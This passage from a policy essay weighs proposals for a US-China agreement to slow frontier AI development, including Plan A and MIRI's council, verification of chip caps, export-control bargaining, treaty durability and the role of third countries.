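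There are signs of this confidence on both sides. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said a Chinese company was likely to lead the world within three to five years, according to iTnews' *China is closing in on US technology lead despite constraints*. Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's models, was more cautious, saying American computing infrastructure was probably 10 to 100 times larger than China's. Kokotajlo expects Chinese leaders to want a deal once they realise that this gap will keep them behind. He thinks the United States is less likely to want one because it is ahead.

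Kokotajlo responds to the complaint that Plan A is too generous to China by saying that negotiators can change the terms, for example by giving the United States a larger share of compute. He also thinks that Americans who don't fear losing control of AI have other reasons to support the plan. A race could make a president or a chief executive powerful enough to end American democracy, and it could frighten other countries into starting a war. But he concedes that presidents and chief executives may be tempted to race for that power, and an agreement would need a president's signature.

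The order of concessions also matters, because the United States can't take back an algorithm once Chinese engineers have learned it. If sharing research raised China's chance of winning a race from 20% to 50%, racing would be worth 0.675 to each country. Both would still prefer an agreement worth 1, but China's threat to leave would be more credible, and it might demand an end to the American advantage in compute. An American negotiator who foresaw this would want to share research in stages, as China opened its data centres and proved where its chips were.

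Friedman similarly recommends that the two countries begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and reversible concessions, and treat Plan A as a distant possibility. This would reduce what either could lose at any one time, but it would take years, and Plan A says the world may have only a few before superintelligence arrives.

### American objections

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject negotiated limits altogether. They believe Beijing wants an agreement because it intends to cheat. In their view, American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it. They argue that China is also behind, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They cite as precedents Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other countries knew about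 and did little to punish, and Soviet violations during the Cold War.

The point about the courts is a real difficulty. If Chinese leaders can cheat more easily, an agreement with weak inspections would hurt the United States more. The German case, though, supports planning the response in advance, since the Allies detected the violations and then failed to act. An American president could also leave a treaty that China had broken, so American companies would be bound only until the government found out about the violation.

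Dodge and Hochberg consider verification nearly impossible because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. This is a good argument against trying to police every use of AI, but a weaker one against counting chips or limiting very large training runs. Dodge and Hochberg also want the United States to deny China advanced hardware, including chips already in circulation. To do that, American officials would have to track many of the same chips that treaty inspectors would have to find.

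McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, is open to an eventual agreement but thinks China won't negotiate seriously while it believes it can catch up. McGuire, who led AI policy towards China in Biden's National Security Council, would limit the talks to safety and close the gaps in export controls, which he estimates could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He thinks China would then have reason to accept limits in exchange for modest constraints on American AI. He rejects both loosening controls in the hope of good faith and waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis, which led within a year to the first US-Soviet hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

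A longer American lead would make cheating easier to respond to. In the simplified version of Gan's model, tripling the follower's lag from eight months to 24 would triple the response window, if nothing else changed. But a longer lead would also give the United States less reason to sign. If its chance of winning rose from 80% to 95%, racing would be worth about 1.28 to the United States and 0.07 to China. China might then accept almost any terms, but American leaders would still have to be willing to offer some. China might also turn to sabotage instead of negotiation if it expected to do so badly in a race.

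### Chinese objections

Chinese objections to a slowdown are mostly about who would benefit from it. China's leaders do not deny that AI is dangerous. Premier Li Qiang warned in June 2026 of "losing control of technology" if regulation failed to keep up, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down while urging Washington to tighten its controls on chip exports to China. In Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said that American companies wanted others to slow down while they kept running. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings about runaway AI a packaged story that protects investors. Global Times belongs to the Communist Party, so its choice of experts reflects the official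 line more than the range of Chinese opinion. But a proposal to slow development and also cut off China's chips does give Chinese readers a reason to be suspicious.

Dodge and Hochberg accuse China of wanting to slow others down so that it can catch up, while Ma accuses American companies of wanting to slow others down so that they can stay ahead. The first accusation fits an agreement to share research, which would help the follower, and the second fits a cap based on each country's present number of chips, which would help the leader. Negotiators could therefore address some of the suspicion by showing both sides where each would stand after five years under the proposed terms.

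Other Chinese objections are to slowing down at all. Gao Wen told the December forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gong Ke said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

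Scholars who want cooperation still expect it to be limited. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University, Sun Chenghao writes that China and the United States are unlikely to open their most sensitive military systems to each other soon. He would begin with civilian risks and the existing understanding on nuclear weapons. Qi Haotian expects neither side to make the first concession on military AI, although both could lose their security even if they win the race.

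In the same collection, Lu Chuanying contrasts an American strategy built around the most capable models with a Chinese one that spreads AI through factories, public services and computing networks. A ceiling on the size of training runs would therefore mainly constrain the American strategy. A cap on the total number of chips would hurt China more, because it wants many more chips for ordinary uses and starts with fewer. So China might accept a training ceiling more readily than a chip cap, even though a chip cap is easier to verify.

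### Will the next president keep the promise?

China would also have to consider how long an American promise would last. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, under a new president. In 2025 the Commerce Department cancelled a Biden-era rule on chip exports two days before it was due to take effect. American policy on AI can also change within weeks. On 12 June 2026 the government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic withdrew one of them from the public. Officials later lifted the restriction on that model, according to Brookings.

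A president could make an agreement without the Senate, but the next president could cancel it just as easily. A formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and even a treaty might not last, since President Trump withdrew from the INF Treaty, which the Senate had approved. Sun is reassured that administrations of both parties have kept talking to China about AI, but talking is much easier than keeping a limit that hurts American companies.

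An agreement signed in 2029 and lasting until 2040 would have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. Friedman cites Plan A's own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Spread evenly, that is about 6% a year. A benefit due in the tenth year would have only about an even chance of arriving, so each government would want to receive its main benefits early and make its concessions late.

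Americans have similar doubts about China. Friedman adds that Plan A would require each country to behave like the other. Washington would have to direct private companies the way Beijing does, and Beijing would have to let outsiders audit the state. Laws passed in advance could help reassure China, but an equivalent that would reassure Americans is harder to think of.

### What relief from export controls could buy

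Beijing has asked for looser controls on chips more consistently than for anything else. Sheehan opposes offering this in exchange for safety measures, because a government that tests its models only as a favour to a rival will do it badly. His objection seems right for testing, which depends on people looking hard for problems. It applies less to a cap on chips, because inspectors could verify the cap even if China had agreed to it reluctantly. Friedman includes conditional relief from the controls among the measures worth trying.

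Washington could offer several kinds of relief, which differ in how easily it could take them back. It could cut off rented computing power in American-owned data centres within a day. It couldn't recover chips after delivery, though it could stop selling more. Chipmaking machines would be worth the most to China, since Yao named the shortage of them as the main technical obstacle. They would also be the riskiest to sell, because China could use them for years to make its own chips. The Dutch supplier could refuse to service the machines, but this would take time to have an effect.

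China would probably rank these offers in the opposite order. Friedman notes that the Party considers technological self-reliance essential to its own security, and rented chips would leave Chinese companies dependent on the US government. The Chinese government told companies to avoid the H20 even when they could buy it. Permission to buy American chips is therefore worth less to China than its complaints suggest, and may become less valuable as Huawei's chips improve.

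Relief from export controls could persuade China to join, but the added compute would also shorten the response window and make the agreement harder to keep. The two sides could limit this danger by allowing chip sales only to data centres that inspectors monitor. China could then buy chips for each site it declared, and the United States could stop deliveries if inspectors lost access.

Kokotajlo worries that smuggling would get in the way of any such bargain, because even an honest Chinese government might not know where all its chips were. He would either repeal the export controls or enforce them properly. Repeal would let companies buy chips openly and keep ordinary records, while strict enforcement would mean fewer chips went missing. The current, poorly enforced controls restrict China enough to cause resentment but leave hundreds of thousands of chips unaccounted for.

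### What other countries could spoil or supply

An agreement between the United States and China could fail because of a country that never signed it. MIRI's team estimates that if only those two stopped, the next developer would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years. Because the team's proposed limit on training runs is low, many countries would also have the means to break the rules. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s, worth about $31 million, could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in a month. The coalition would offer other countries security and access to AI for permitted uses. It would deny chips and chip-making equipment to those that stayed out, and could go on to impose sanctions or disrupt their projects.

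Plan A would bring in other countries as near-observers, which would have little say over the rules but follow them in exchange for data centres, access to AI systems and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls this arrangement a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. But Plan A would publish frontier research for everyone, so a country with enough chips could catch up quickly. Kokotajlo accepts that the agreement couldn't stay bilateral and expects most major countries to join within a year or two.

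Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea already have a strong position because of their place in the chip supply chain. An agreement controlling chip supply would require their factories to admit inspectors and turn away customers. Friedman expects each country to bargain for exemptions, technology or security guarantees. Taiwan's case is the hardest because China claims the island as its territory. Beijing would object to Taiwanese officials taking part as equals, and Taiwan would have good reason to object to Chinese inspectors working in its factories.

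Many other governments would resent a council of only China and the United States. Sun writes that cooperation between the two should not become a "G2". A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said in June that AI is not the exclusive domain of major countries, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation and promotes its freely available models to developing countries as a cheap alternative to Western ones. By mid-July, no country had formally announced that it would join the organisation, according to The Standard's *China's Xi to outline AI diplomacy vision at key Shanghai forum*.

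MIRI's Executive Council would give China as much power as the United States, which no wider body is likely to offer. But China would have to help stop developing countries from training their own advanced models, after telling them that AI should belong to everyone. China might therefore insist on a role for the United Nations, even if it and the United States made the important decisions.
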